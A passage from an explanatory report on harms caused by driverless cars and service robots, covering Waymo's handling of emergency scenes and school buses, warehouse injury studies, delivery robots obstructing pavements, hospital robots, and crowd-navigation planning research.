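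Austin's main workaround is to keep driverless cars away from major emergencies. The city expects companies to draw an electronic boundary of about 1,000 feet around each one, which their cars will not cross. On 1 March, the boundary came late and was much smaller than that. Drawing it sooner would not have helped with a car that was already inside.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

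According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged that the delays contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

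This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical case where remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, hardly any car waits long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are standing at junctions, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Each request is cautious and reasonable, but together they delay the people stuck behind the cars, and a car designed to assess only its own junction doesn't take that delay into account.

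Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, made a similar point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and suggested that this may be hard to fix if the company's system treats each car as independent. He also objected to counting a stop in a live traffic lane as a safe fallback. The industry classes Waymo's cars as "level 4", meaning that they need no human driver to rescue them within their service area. Smith wrote that a car that pauses in traffic to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

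Waymo suspended its service during the outage and told its cars to pull over and park, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. That should help in another blackout, but Smith pointed out that if the outage had also cut wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help.

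### The regulator's letter and Texas's rules

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that is inadequate even though nothing in it has broken. He also rejected the usual excuse, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

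Any one driverless car may rarely block an ambulance, but a city or a company with thousands of cars on the road has to deal with the problem regularly. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which responders had to take control of a Waymo car during an emergency. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local media reports that in late May a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

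Morrison asked developers to bring their solutions to meetings, which the agency would schedule by the end of July, so their answers did not have to be public. Waymo, whose cars seemed to be the letter's main concern, declined to comment for Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). The company had been only slightly more open in Austin, where it did not attend the April meeting but told The Austin Chronicle that it had given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the shooting response, with planned improvements. It also says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

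The letter has little force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a call to action that names no company and sets no performance standard, though Morrison warned that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers. Without a standard, it is unclear what would count as a solution. For example, the car on Nueces Street was gone within two minutes of the officer's arrival, but nobody has said whether that is acceptable.

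Texas's binding rules require little of a driverless car at an emergency scene. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a driver, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and insurance, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The Texas Legislature defined that condition as "stable and stopped", so a car stopped in an ambulance's path would also meet the definition.

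Companies must also file an emergency plan that tells firefighters, police and paramedics how to interact with the car, but this leaves much of the work of understanding the car to people who are already busy with the emergency. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page shows that Waymo had a plan on file with the state by late February, before the shooting.

Police can still enforce traffic law, but TxDMV acts against an authorisation only when a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. A blocked ambulance does not fit that test well, because the patient was already injured and the car only makes the injury worse. The Nueces Street case would probably not meet the test if the ambulance service is right that nobody suffered. Austin cannot set a stricter test because a 2017 state law bars cities from regulating driverless cars.

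### Getting out of the school bus's way

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars often stopped, then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own explanation of how this happened.

Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including school buses. This feature did not cause cars to pass stopped school buses until a software release changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. The release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off to let it proceed.

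The error falls mainly under this report's category *not predicted*. The software represented the bus and took the bus driver's convenience into account, but it wrongly predicted what the bus would do next. A bus with its arm out has stopped to let children on or off, so waiting doesn't impede it. Waymo noted that the car's ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional as it drove past. That reduces the danger, but a school bus can hide a child until the last moment, as the double-parked SUV did in Santa Monica.

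The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September 2025. The same month, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation and Waymo's engineers found the fault. The company installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. In one, a car went past "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault it had found, all between 25 September and 14 November. Citations and recorded violations are different counts, but the gap suggests that the cars had more than one fault in how they handled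 school buses.

Waymo filed a formal recall of the software on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. Its chief safety officer said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo reported making updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though the fix was still rolling out for half that month. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. The district's police chief said the company did not agree with the district's risk assessment, according to Wilkins' *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

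School Transportation News reported that Austin's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January 2026, and Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's had risen to nine since May 2025. Any Atlanta violations from May would predate the software release that Waymo blamed.

The best-documented case is from 12 January, when a Waymo car without passengers met a school bus picking up students in Austin. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an employee in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

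The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and stayed stopped, and a person then gave it false information. But the software still relied on a person to determine whether a bus with strobing red lights and two stop arms out was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

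Both statements may be true. Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix, with none recently, if the later ones fell mostly between late November and March. But the local totals do not show a majority after the fix. Austin had 19 violations by the time of its November letter and about 25 by March, and Atlanta went from six to nine. NHTSA must be counting incidents that the districts did not, or leaving out some that they did.

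Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging but limited evidence. A car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools close for much of the summer. Comparing the cars with human drivers would also require knowing how many stopped school buses each encountered, in order to calculate violation rates.

### Can rules be added one at a time?

If NHTSA finds that the fix failed, there could be two explanations. The new software may still let a car drive off because it calculates that it is in the bus's way. That would be poor engineering of a single rule, which Waymo could repair without any deeper change. Or the rule may work, and cars may be passing buses for other reasons, such as failing to recognise the signals or getting a wrong answer from remote staff. In that case, the patch would have fixed only one cause of the mistake.

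The case for adding rules is strong for school buses. The Autopian calls them possibly the most consistent and distinctive kind of vehicle on the road, both in how they look and in what drivers must do around them. The law is explicit, and engineers can test a rule such as "stay stopped while the arm is out". A school district police officer complained to The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". But once Waymo gets a rule right, one update gives it to every car in its fleet of thousands, while each human driver has to learn it separately. The figures since March are at least consistent with Waymo having got the school bus rule right. Its low rate of injury crashes also suggests that a company can make a lot of progress without solving the general problem.

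The original fault came from two rules that Waymo's cars already had, one about stopping for school buses and another about not impeding them. A change to the forecasts brought the two into conflict. The recall remedy ranks staying stopped above not impeding the bus. Each new rule may need ranking against the existing ones. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and although most will never conflict on the road, somebody has to find the ones that do. A driver who knows why the bus has stopped does not need the ranking, because she can see that moving would achieve nothing.

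Emergency scenes also vary much more than school buses, and no single sign marks when a street becomes an ambulance corridor. City driving involves many other special cases. In May 2026, Waymo issued a recall because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places the same month to re-examine how its cars handled construction zones.

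The Albanian news site Albeu reported that Waymo recalled software in June that had let its cars enter closed roadworks, and that the cars were banned from California's freeways in November after again entering closed sections (*SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, 2026). On 18 November, Weaver reported that Waymo had stopped all driverless freeway trips after two incidents prompted California regulators to step in (*Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026).

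Giving driverless cars a general understanding of what people are doing would not guarantee safe driving either. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, and they presumably knew what a school bus was for, as did the remote employee who answered "No". Understanding a scene does not make a driver pay attention or obey the law, and it is much harder to test for than a rule about stop arms.

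For school buses, a firm rule is probably enough if the software recognises the bus reliably and no courtesy feature can override the rule. For emergency scenes, the evidence favours something more general, but developers can make improvements before cars are able to understand a mass shooting. They can program a car that cannot interpret a scene to avoid stopping across a street, to follow an officer's directions over the traffic light, and to contact a remote employee quickly. Axios expects that companies will have to choose between better technology and more remote staff. The blackout shows the limit of relying on staff, because many cars need help at once in a large emergency.

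NHTSA also intends to "identify the causes" of the incidents that followed the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Those causes will matter more than the number of incidents. If a dozen incidents all came from the old conflict between stopping and not impeding, the software would need a better patch, but a dozen unrelated causes would be much stronger evidence that the software does not represent why a school bus has stopped.

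## What harm do service robots do?

Service robots do jobs such as cleaning floors, moving goods around warehouses and carrying medicines between hospital wards. Most are much slower than cars. Coco Robotics, which delivers restaurant meals in Chicago, says its robots have a top speed of about 5 mph (The Spokesman-Review, *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*). At that speed, a robot has about one-sixtieth of the kinetic energy it would have at 39 mph, the speed of the Tempe crash. Deaths are therefore much less likely, and the harms are instead problems such as strained shoulders, blocked pavements and extra work. Official investigations are rare, so the evidence comes mostly from press reports, interviews and workplace injury records.

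### Asleep on the floor

On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on the floor at home when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. The pain woke her, but she could not free herself and called the fire service. Two paramedics removed her hair from the nozzle, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). She lost several strands but was not seriously injured.

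The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* reports that a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up its owner's hair while she slept, apparently mistaking it for dust. Robot vacuum cleaners have sensors that detect obstacles, stairs and debris. They register a sleeping person's head as an obstacle at most, and the hair spread around it as debris. A better dust detector would not have helped, because a vacuum cleaner should pick up loose hair, and this hair differed only in being attached to somebody. The woman was *not represented*, even though she was the machine's owner and user rather than a bystander.

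Saisubramanian and colleagues say the problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, and they list cultural differences between users and developers among the causes of such surprises. They call the machine a Roomba, which is made by the American company iRobot. But Crowe (2015) added an update to *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* in which iRobot said the machine was not one of its models. This weakens the cultural explanation, because if a Korean company built the cleaner for Korean homes, where people commonly sit and sleep on the floor, its designers had good reason to expect heads at floor level.

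Crowe also reported that the cleaner ran for more than a minute after it caught her hair. A motor that cut out as soon as the nozzle jammed would have spared her most of that time, without needing any model of a person.

Nobody knows how often this happens. iRobot alone had sold well over 10 million Roombas by then, so serious injuries are probably rare. But newspapers heard about the Changwon case because the fire service attended and supplied a photograph, and there is no record of people who free themselves with scissors.

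### Injured by the pace of work

A robot can also injure people without touching them. Amazon began using robots in its warehouses in 2014, and they took over much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking. People still pick the items for each order by hand.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots, but 77% more non-severe ones. The injury records covered 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. According to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an account of the study by George Mason University, Greenwood's employer, severe injuries are those that cause people to miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are mostly sprains, strains and the effects of repeated movement, and often lead to lighter duties but not to days off.

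With these percentages, robots raise a warehouse's total injuries if it previously had more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones (0.40 ÷ 0.77 = 0.52). An employer could still defend the exchange if a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one, since robots would prevent 40 severe injuries for every 77 non-severe ones they added if the two kinds were equally common at first. A broken leg is surely more than twice as bad as a mild sprain. It is less clear that a fall that keeps someone off work for two days is twice as bad as a shoulder that hurts for years, and the study's categories are based on days off work rather than pain.

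An earlier analysis seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries. The news organisation Reveal obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher in those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, describes these as serious injuries in *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*.

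The two findings could both be right if "serious" included injuries that put people on lighter duties. The table applies the percentages from Burtch and colleagues to an invented warehouse.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Worker misses days | 3 | 3 × 0.60 = 1.8 |
| Worker misses no days | 10 | 10 × 1.77 = 17.7 |
| Total | 13 | 19.5 |

The total is 50% higher with robots, although fewer people miss work. However, these starting numbers were chosen to make the findings agree. If the warehouse had begun with equal numbers of both kinds, the total would have risen by only about 19%, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. Reveal's figure is also only a correlation, and warehouses with robots may differ in other ways.

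Amazon disputed Reveal's category of "serious injury" and said that the recovery time it gives workers had inflated the numbers. Generous leave could make Amazon look worse than other companies, but it would not explain a difference between Amazon's own warehouses unless the company gave more leave at those with robots.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the extra non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. In the thousands of online posts they analysed, some Amazon workers described working with robots as "not physically exhausting", but workers also reported having to pick two to three times as many items an hour in some cases. A worker who went from picking 100 items an hour to 250 would make 2,500 reaches in a ten-hour shift instead of 1,000, and would no longer rest her arms while walking between shelves. Some workers described burnout, and others said they "zone out".

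The timing of the injuries supports this explanation. During the busiest periods, such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, the ratio of sprains and strains to cuts, bruises and fractures rose in warehouses with robots compared with those without. A lasting difference between the buildings or their staff would not explain this temporary rise.

The choice of measure can hide this harm. If the pick rate doubled and non-severe injuries per hour rose by 77%, there would be about 11% fewer of these injuries per item. A company that tracked injuries per item would report an improvement even though its workers were getting hurt more often.

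In these warehouses, the worker's shoulder is *not valued*, because a system that counts only items per hour has no term for strain, even if it perfectly represents the worker as someone who can pick 250 items. Managers are largely to blame, since they set the quotas, so a cleverer robot would not fix the problem. George Mason University recommends rotating tasks and setting realistic performance goals. But the robots make the higher quota possible, and employers buy them to raise productivity, so the quota is tied to the decision to use robots.

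Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, told Fortune (2019) that engineers build ergonomic design into the systems from the start. That may well be true, and the design may have reduced the strain of each reach, but it does not limit how many reaches a worker makes in a shift. University of Illinois researcher Beth Gutelius said she rarely heard workers describe the partnership with robots as harmonious. Workers would be well placed to explain how a quota affects their shoulders, and OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* argues that companies should involve them from the beginning in designing how robots fit into the job.

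### Broken glass and blocked pavements

Employers must keep records of warehouse workers' injuries. The people who meet a delivery robot on the pavement do not work for the company that runs it, and most of them have not ordered a delivery.

Coco's robots began delivering restaurant meals in Chicago in 2024, and Serve Robotics' robots followed in autumn 2025. Both companies operate under a city pilot programme that runs until May 2027. In March 2026, a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter and shattered it. Two days later, a Coco robot broke another. The Spokesman-Review's report mentions no injuries, but people wait for buses in these shelters, so whether anyone was hurt depended partly on luck. City officials said the companies would pay for the repairs.

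Coco called its crash "rare" and said that none of its robots had hit a structure like this in more than one million miles of deliveries. One collision is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if its robots averaged three such collisions per million miles, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing at most one in a million miles. In Chicago, the two companies reported a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles. If a handful means five, that is about one every 6,000 miles, but the reports also cover harm to robots. People apparently tipped over three Serve robots in December, and someone had to recover a Coco robot from a canal.

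The clearest injury in Chicago was to a 33-year-old man who said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. A company might record someone who walks away as unhurt even if a hospital records an injury, and cities rely heavily on what companies report.

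It is also unclear how many of these incidents were caused by the robots' software. Companies can have employees steer pavement robots remotely, and neither Coco nor Serve said in its statement who or what was in control when the shelters broke. A remote driver may have hit the glass because of human error or a poor video picture, or the software may have failed to detect a transparent panel. Security footage would look the same in either case, and the city's incident figures do not separate the two. The Chicago record is therefore not yet enough to estimate how often the robots cause harm when they steer themselves.

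People complain more often about robots getting in their way than about injuries. MyJoyOnline reports that John Roberts, a Chicago resident, liked the robots until he and his family had to dodge one on a walk. He started a petition, with about 4,400 signatures, to suspend the robots until the city has tested their safety and set clear rules. Roberts says that people frequently step into the street to avoid the robots, and that there have been reports of robots blocking emergency vehicles. He gives no numbers, and people may have signed the petition without having been harmed themselves. Even so, the robots are now banned from two small areas of the city.

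In Glendale, California, Councillor Ardy Kassakhian said he had seen broken-down robots in the way and a "stand-off" between a delivery robot and an elderly person. A robot that stops whenever somebody is in front of it avoids a collision, but it still takes up space on the pavement, and the person has to work out what it will do next. Robots can also obstruct each other. In Miami, a transport consultant watched two of them block each other until one backed out.

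Glendale's council was considering a temporary ban, partly because nobody had asked the city for permission. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco limits them to less busy areas. Starship Technologies, which operates in several British cities, replies that its robots are "polite" and "programmed to be careful", and that they have fitted into daily life there since 2018. Such care mainly prevents collisions and does not settle who should give way on a narrow pavement.

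Another objection comes from the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain, whose members include delivery drivers who could lose their jobs to the robots. The robots are meant to replace couriers' trips, so that loss would not be a side effect in this report's sense.

### More work for hospital staff

A hospital has more control than a city over where robots go, but it cannot easily keep them away from busy people. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) did ethnographic research, the close study of people in their everyday setting, at a hospital where an autonomous robot called TUG carried supplies such as drugs and linen between wards and could use the lifts by itself. They compared medical units with post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth. Staff in the two kinds of unit reacted very differently to TUG, and the robot's design alone could not explain the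 difference because both had the same machine in the same hospital.

Staff in the post-partum units made the robot part of their routine, but in the medical units it disrupted work and staff resisted it. Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients, whose needs shaped how staff worked and used the space. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot was more trouble than help. Their corridors were also busier and more cluttered, so the robot often had difficulty there.

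*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) describes a cancer unit where staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. The robot came at fixed hours and needed somebody to load it, and if nobody was there, the job did not get done. In the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always available to load the linen.

The robot also announced its arrival aloud, even when staff were busy. A nurse who was on the phone threatened to kick it in the camera, and some of her colleagues did kick it, according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog's copy of a press account. Another employee complained that staff stood aside for patients, while the robot "just barrels right on". These remarks are second-hand, but they fit the study's finding about interruptions. The robot could detect a nurse in a corridor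 as an obstacle, but it did not represent whether she was busy. By 2010 its maker, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010).

The units differed in their patients, clutter and staffing all at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. A quieter robot would have helped a lot if interruptions were the main problem, but little if the main problem was that nobody was free to load it.

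*How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports a similar problem with a robot that was much more careful around people. In 2016, a Danish hospital bought mobile robots to pull heavy carts of cutlery through its basement so kitchen staff would not have to. In May 2020, the researchers interviewed 26 employees, including 16 kitchen staff, and watched two of the robots at work.

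The hospital's narrow basement corridors had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks. Nobody had assigned the robots to either. The hospital painted robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots left them to avoid people and things on the floor. They drove slowly for safety and stopped when anything came too close. A robot that could not get round a box left in its way might wait there while its battery ran down.

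Each of these behaviours protected people from a collision, but together they slowed everybody down. Eight of the 16 kitchen staff did the robots' tasks themselves because they felt they could not rely on the robots. They could see on a tablet where the robots were, but not what the robots were doing. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the kitchen staff ended up looking after the robots that were supposed to relieve them.

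The porters were worse off in one respect, because they had never stood to gain anything from the robots. They got stuck behind slow machines that did another department's work. Some porters stopped the robots on purpose, and frustrated workers switched robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Leaving the porters out of the plan also caused problems for the kitchen staff the robots were meant to help, who couldn't tell whether a missing robot had a technical fault or had been disabled by a colleague.

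This evidence comes from one hospital basement, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup did not measure how much lifting the robots saved. The robots may have reduced strain on the kitchen staff's backs even though they frustrated them. The hospital had not tested the robots before installing them, and the researchers think a trial might have revealed the problems in time to make changes.

Larger studies have not settled whether hospital robots save work overall. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) says evidence about staff capacity is less mature than research on routing and scheduling, and cites a review that found relatively few studies designed around nurses' workload. It argues that hospitals should measure the time staff get back as well as the number of trips the robots make. A count of trips in the Danish basement would have included deliveries that somebody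 had to monitor on a tablet.

Some hospitals have stopped using service robots. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* covers the withdrawal of 14 delivery robots and advises hospitals to check first that such robots suit existing routines, that nurses want them and that the lifts can take them. Some developers have tried to make robots more considerate of staff. According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, the founders of Diligent Robotics wanted their hospital robot, Moxi, to manage busy hallways and respond to people in a "socially intelligent" way. Serve, the owner of one of the robots that broke a Chicago bus shelter, bought Diligent for $29 million in January 2026.

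### Who loses the use of the pavement?

The porters could switch a robot off, but someone in a wheelchair who meets one on a narrow pavement may have no way past it, and cannot step into the street as Roberts says other pedestrians do. The harm is loss of access, which a robot can cause without touching anyone or even moving.

In *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Tu reports that critics say delivery robots block people who use wheelchairs and other mobility aids. Her article includes the companies' responses, but no wheelchair user's account of an encounter with a robot. David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, says robots should not be on a pavement too narrow for one to pass a wheelchair. That is a sensible hard constraint, but he declined to give a minimum width, so nobody can check whether his robots keep to it.

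Operators also say that their robots can improve access, and this is partly true. Coco's robots need kerb ramps, as wheelchairs do. The company worked out that three ramps would open up a stretch of a busy street in Venice, Los Angeles, and the city added them. Coco also shares the positions of obstacles with a navigation app for blind people. Robot.com recorded about 35,000 data points on pavement conditions last year, though Tu found few signs that cities use such data for repairs. Robot companies and wheelchair users both benefit from ramps, but their interests conflict over pavement width, because each robot takes up some of it.

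Complaints are rare in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots. Trevor Thomas, the official in charge, says that "every once in a while" somebody reports that a robot treated them brusquely. The city would probably hear about frequent injuries, so the rarity of complaints is useful evidence that the robots don't cause constant trouble. It is weaker evidence about obstruction. Suppose 75 robots each pass 200 people a day, and one encounter in 1,000 forces somebody into the road. That would happen 15 times a day, or about 5,500 times a year. If one in 500 of those people complained, the city would receive 11 complaints a year and could fairly call them infrequent.

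People also need to know where to complain. In Glendale, the councillors themselves did not know at first which company had supplied the robots.

Researchers can watch encounters directly, but they must first decide what to count. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) sets out a method in which observers walk alongside delivery robots in busy districts, take notes and interview passers-by. It raises the questions of how close observers should stay to the robot and where an interaction begins and ends. The answers affect any count of obstructions. A wheelchair user who sees a robot ahead and crosses the road early has lost the use of that stretch of pavement, but an observer standing next to the robot might not notice her.

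West Hollywood takes a more formal approach, with a new contract that charges operators annual fees and penalises them when robots break disability-access rules or leave their permitted area. Operators also pay $4 of advertising revenue per robot per day, and all the money goes into a fund for better access. The city expects $40,000 to $80,000 a year. The penalties could also provide a better record than complaints do, because each would refer to a defined violation. But somebody would still have to notice when a robot blocked a wheelchair. The scheme had been running for only three months when Tu described it.

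## Must a robot predict how people will respond to it?

The robots in the Danish hospital basement stopped whenever anything came too close, and the porters behind them had to wait. Many robots similarly treat people as moving obstacles. Their software predicts where each person is heading and plans a path that stays clear of everyone. This works for a trolley rolling down a slope, which keeps its course whatever the robot does. But people step aside for one another, and a robot that doesn't allow for this can get stuck in a crowd that pedestrians walk through easily.

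### Why robots freeze in crowds

Trautman and Krause described this as the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman explained how this happens in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013).

A simple planner assumes that each person will keep walking at their present velocity. Its estimate of that velocity is inexact, so the region where the person might be grows with every second it looks ahead. Suppose the estimate of someone's sideways speed has a standard error of 0.3 metres per second. To have about a 95% chance of avoiding her, the robot must keep clear of a strip 1.2 metres wide one second ahead, but 6 metres wide five seconds ahead. In a corridor 6 metres wide, one person can then block every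 path the planner classes as safe.

Earlier researchers tried to predict each person's path more accurately with better models of how individuals walk, which helps prevent freezing in a sparse crowd. But Trautman showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap between their paths, so the robot has to go round them even if they would let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit the wall while trying to make way.

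His proof treats the known paths as fixed. The planner must find a route through the space that is left, and as more people enter the same area, the best remaining route gets worse without limit. Uncertainty compounds the problem by adding places where somebody might be. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) adds that a dense crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out where it is.

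People get through crowds because they make room for each other, and Trautman considered two ways to build this into the planner. One is to assume that everybody will give way to whatever the robot does. He rejected it because it would make the robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". The other treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

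Each P on the right is a forecast for one walker, made as if nobody else were there. The factor ψ links these forecasts by including the term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²) for every pair of walkers at every moment, where d is the distance between them, h is a safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the term is close to 1 when two walkers are far apart, 0.40 when they are at distance h, and 0.01 when they are in the same spot. This makes any combination of paths that includes a collision very improbable.

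The computer generates many possible paths for each walker and looks for the most probable combination, which may be one where everyone shifts course a little and a gap opens. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, observes how people have moved, and calculates again. If someone doesn't give way, the new observations outweigh the assumption that she will, and the robot goes around her.

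Trautman first tested the method on a video of people walking near the entrance of a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, he gave the planner the same start and destination as a real pedestrian walking through a crowd. He compared its path with the pedestrian's and with the path of a planner that expected no cooperation. The table gives averages calculated from his results. Distances are in pixels, and 13 pixels is about the width of a person's shoulders.

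| | Path length | Closest approach to anyone | Runs with an approach under 13 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian | 378 | 21 | 3 of 10 |
| Joint prediction | 370 | 23 | 1 of 10 |
| No cooperation expected | 403 | 28 | 2 of 10 |

The planner that expected no cooperation took a longer path than the joint planner in every run, by 9% on average. Its detours usually kept it further from people but did not make it reliably safer. At its closest, it came within 8 pixels of a person.

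The people in the video could not react to a robot. They had already made room for the real pedestrian, so these runs show only that the joint planner predicted the gap. Trautman therefore collected data from 488 live runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a version of the joint planner that also allowed for people's different destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not allow for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. These runs are much stronger evidence, although the robot relied on ceiling cameras, which a delivery robot on a pavement would not have.

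Joint prediction does not settle how much of the swerving a robot may fairly leave to people. In a simplified version of the formula, with one robot, one person and bell-curve forecasts of their paths, each one's share of the swerve is proportional to the variance of its forecast. Suppose they must move 60 cm apart. If both forecasts are equally uncertain, the planner predicts that each will move 30 cm. If the standard deviation of the person's forecast is twice the robot's, it predicts that she will move 48 cm and the robot only 12 cm. So when a designer holds the robot tightly to its route, the planner predicts that people will move further aside, even a wheelchair user who has nowhere to go. The planner will correct its prediction when she stays put, but only after the robot has come closer.

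In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) made the robot more responsible for avoiding people. Their software predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks zones where the robot might freeze or get in their way, and steers it around those zones. They report more than 80% less freezing in difficult scenarios. This approach is more considerate when there is space to go around, but in a corridor that is full from wall to wall, somebody has to make room.

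### Cutting in because the other driver will brake

Cars have the same problem at busy junctions. Suppose a car needs a gap of 6 seconds to turn across traffic that arrives at random. If a vehicle comes every 5 seconds on average, the car will wait about 6 seconds on average. The average wait rises to about half a minute if a vehicle comes every 2 seconds, and to more than 6 minutes if one comes every second. Human drivers rarely wait that long, because another driver slows down to let them through.

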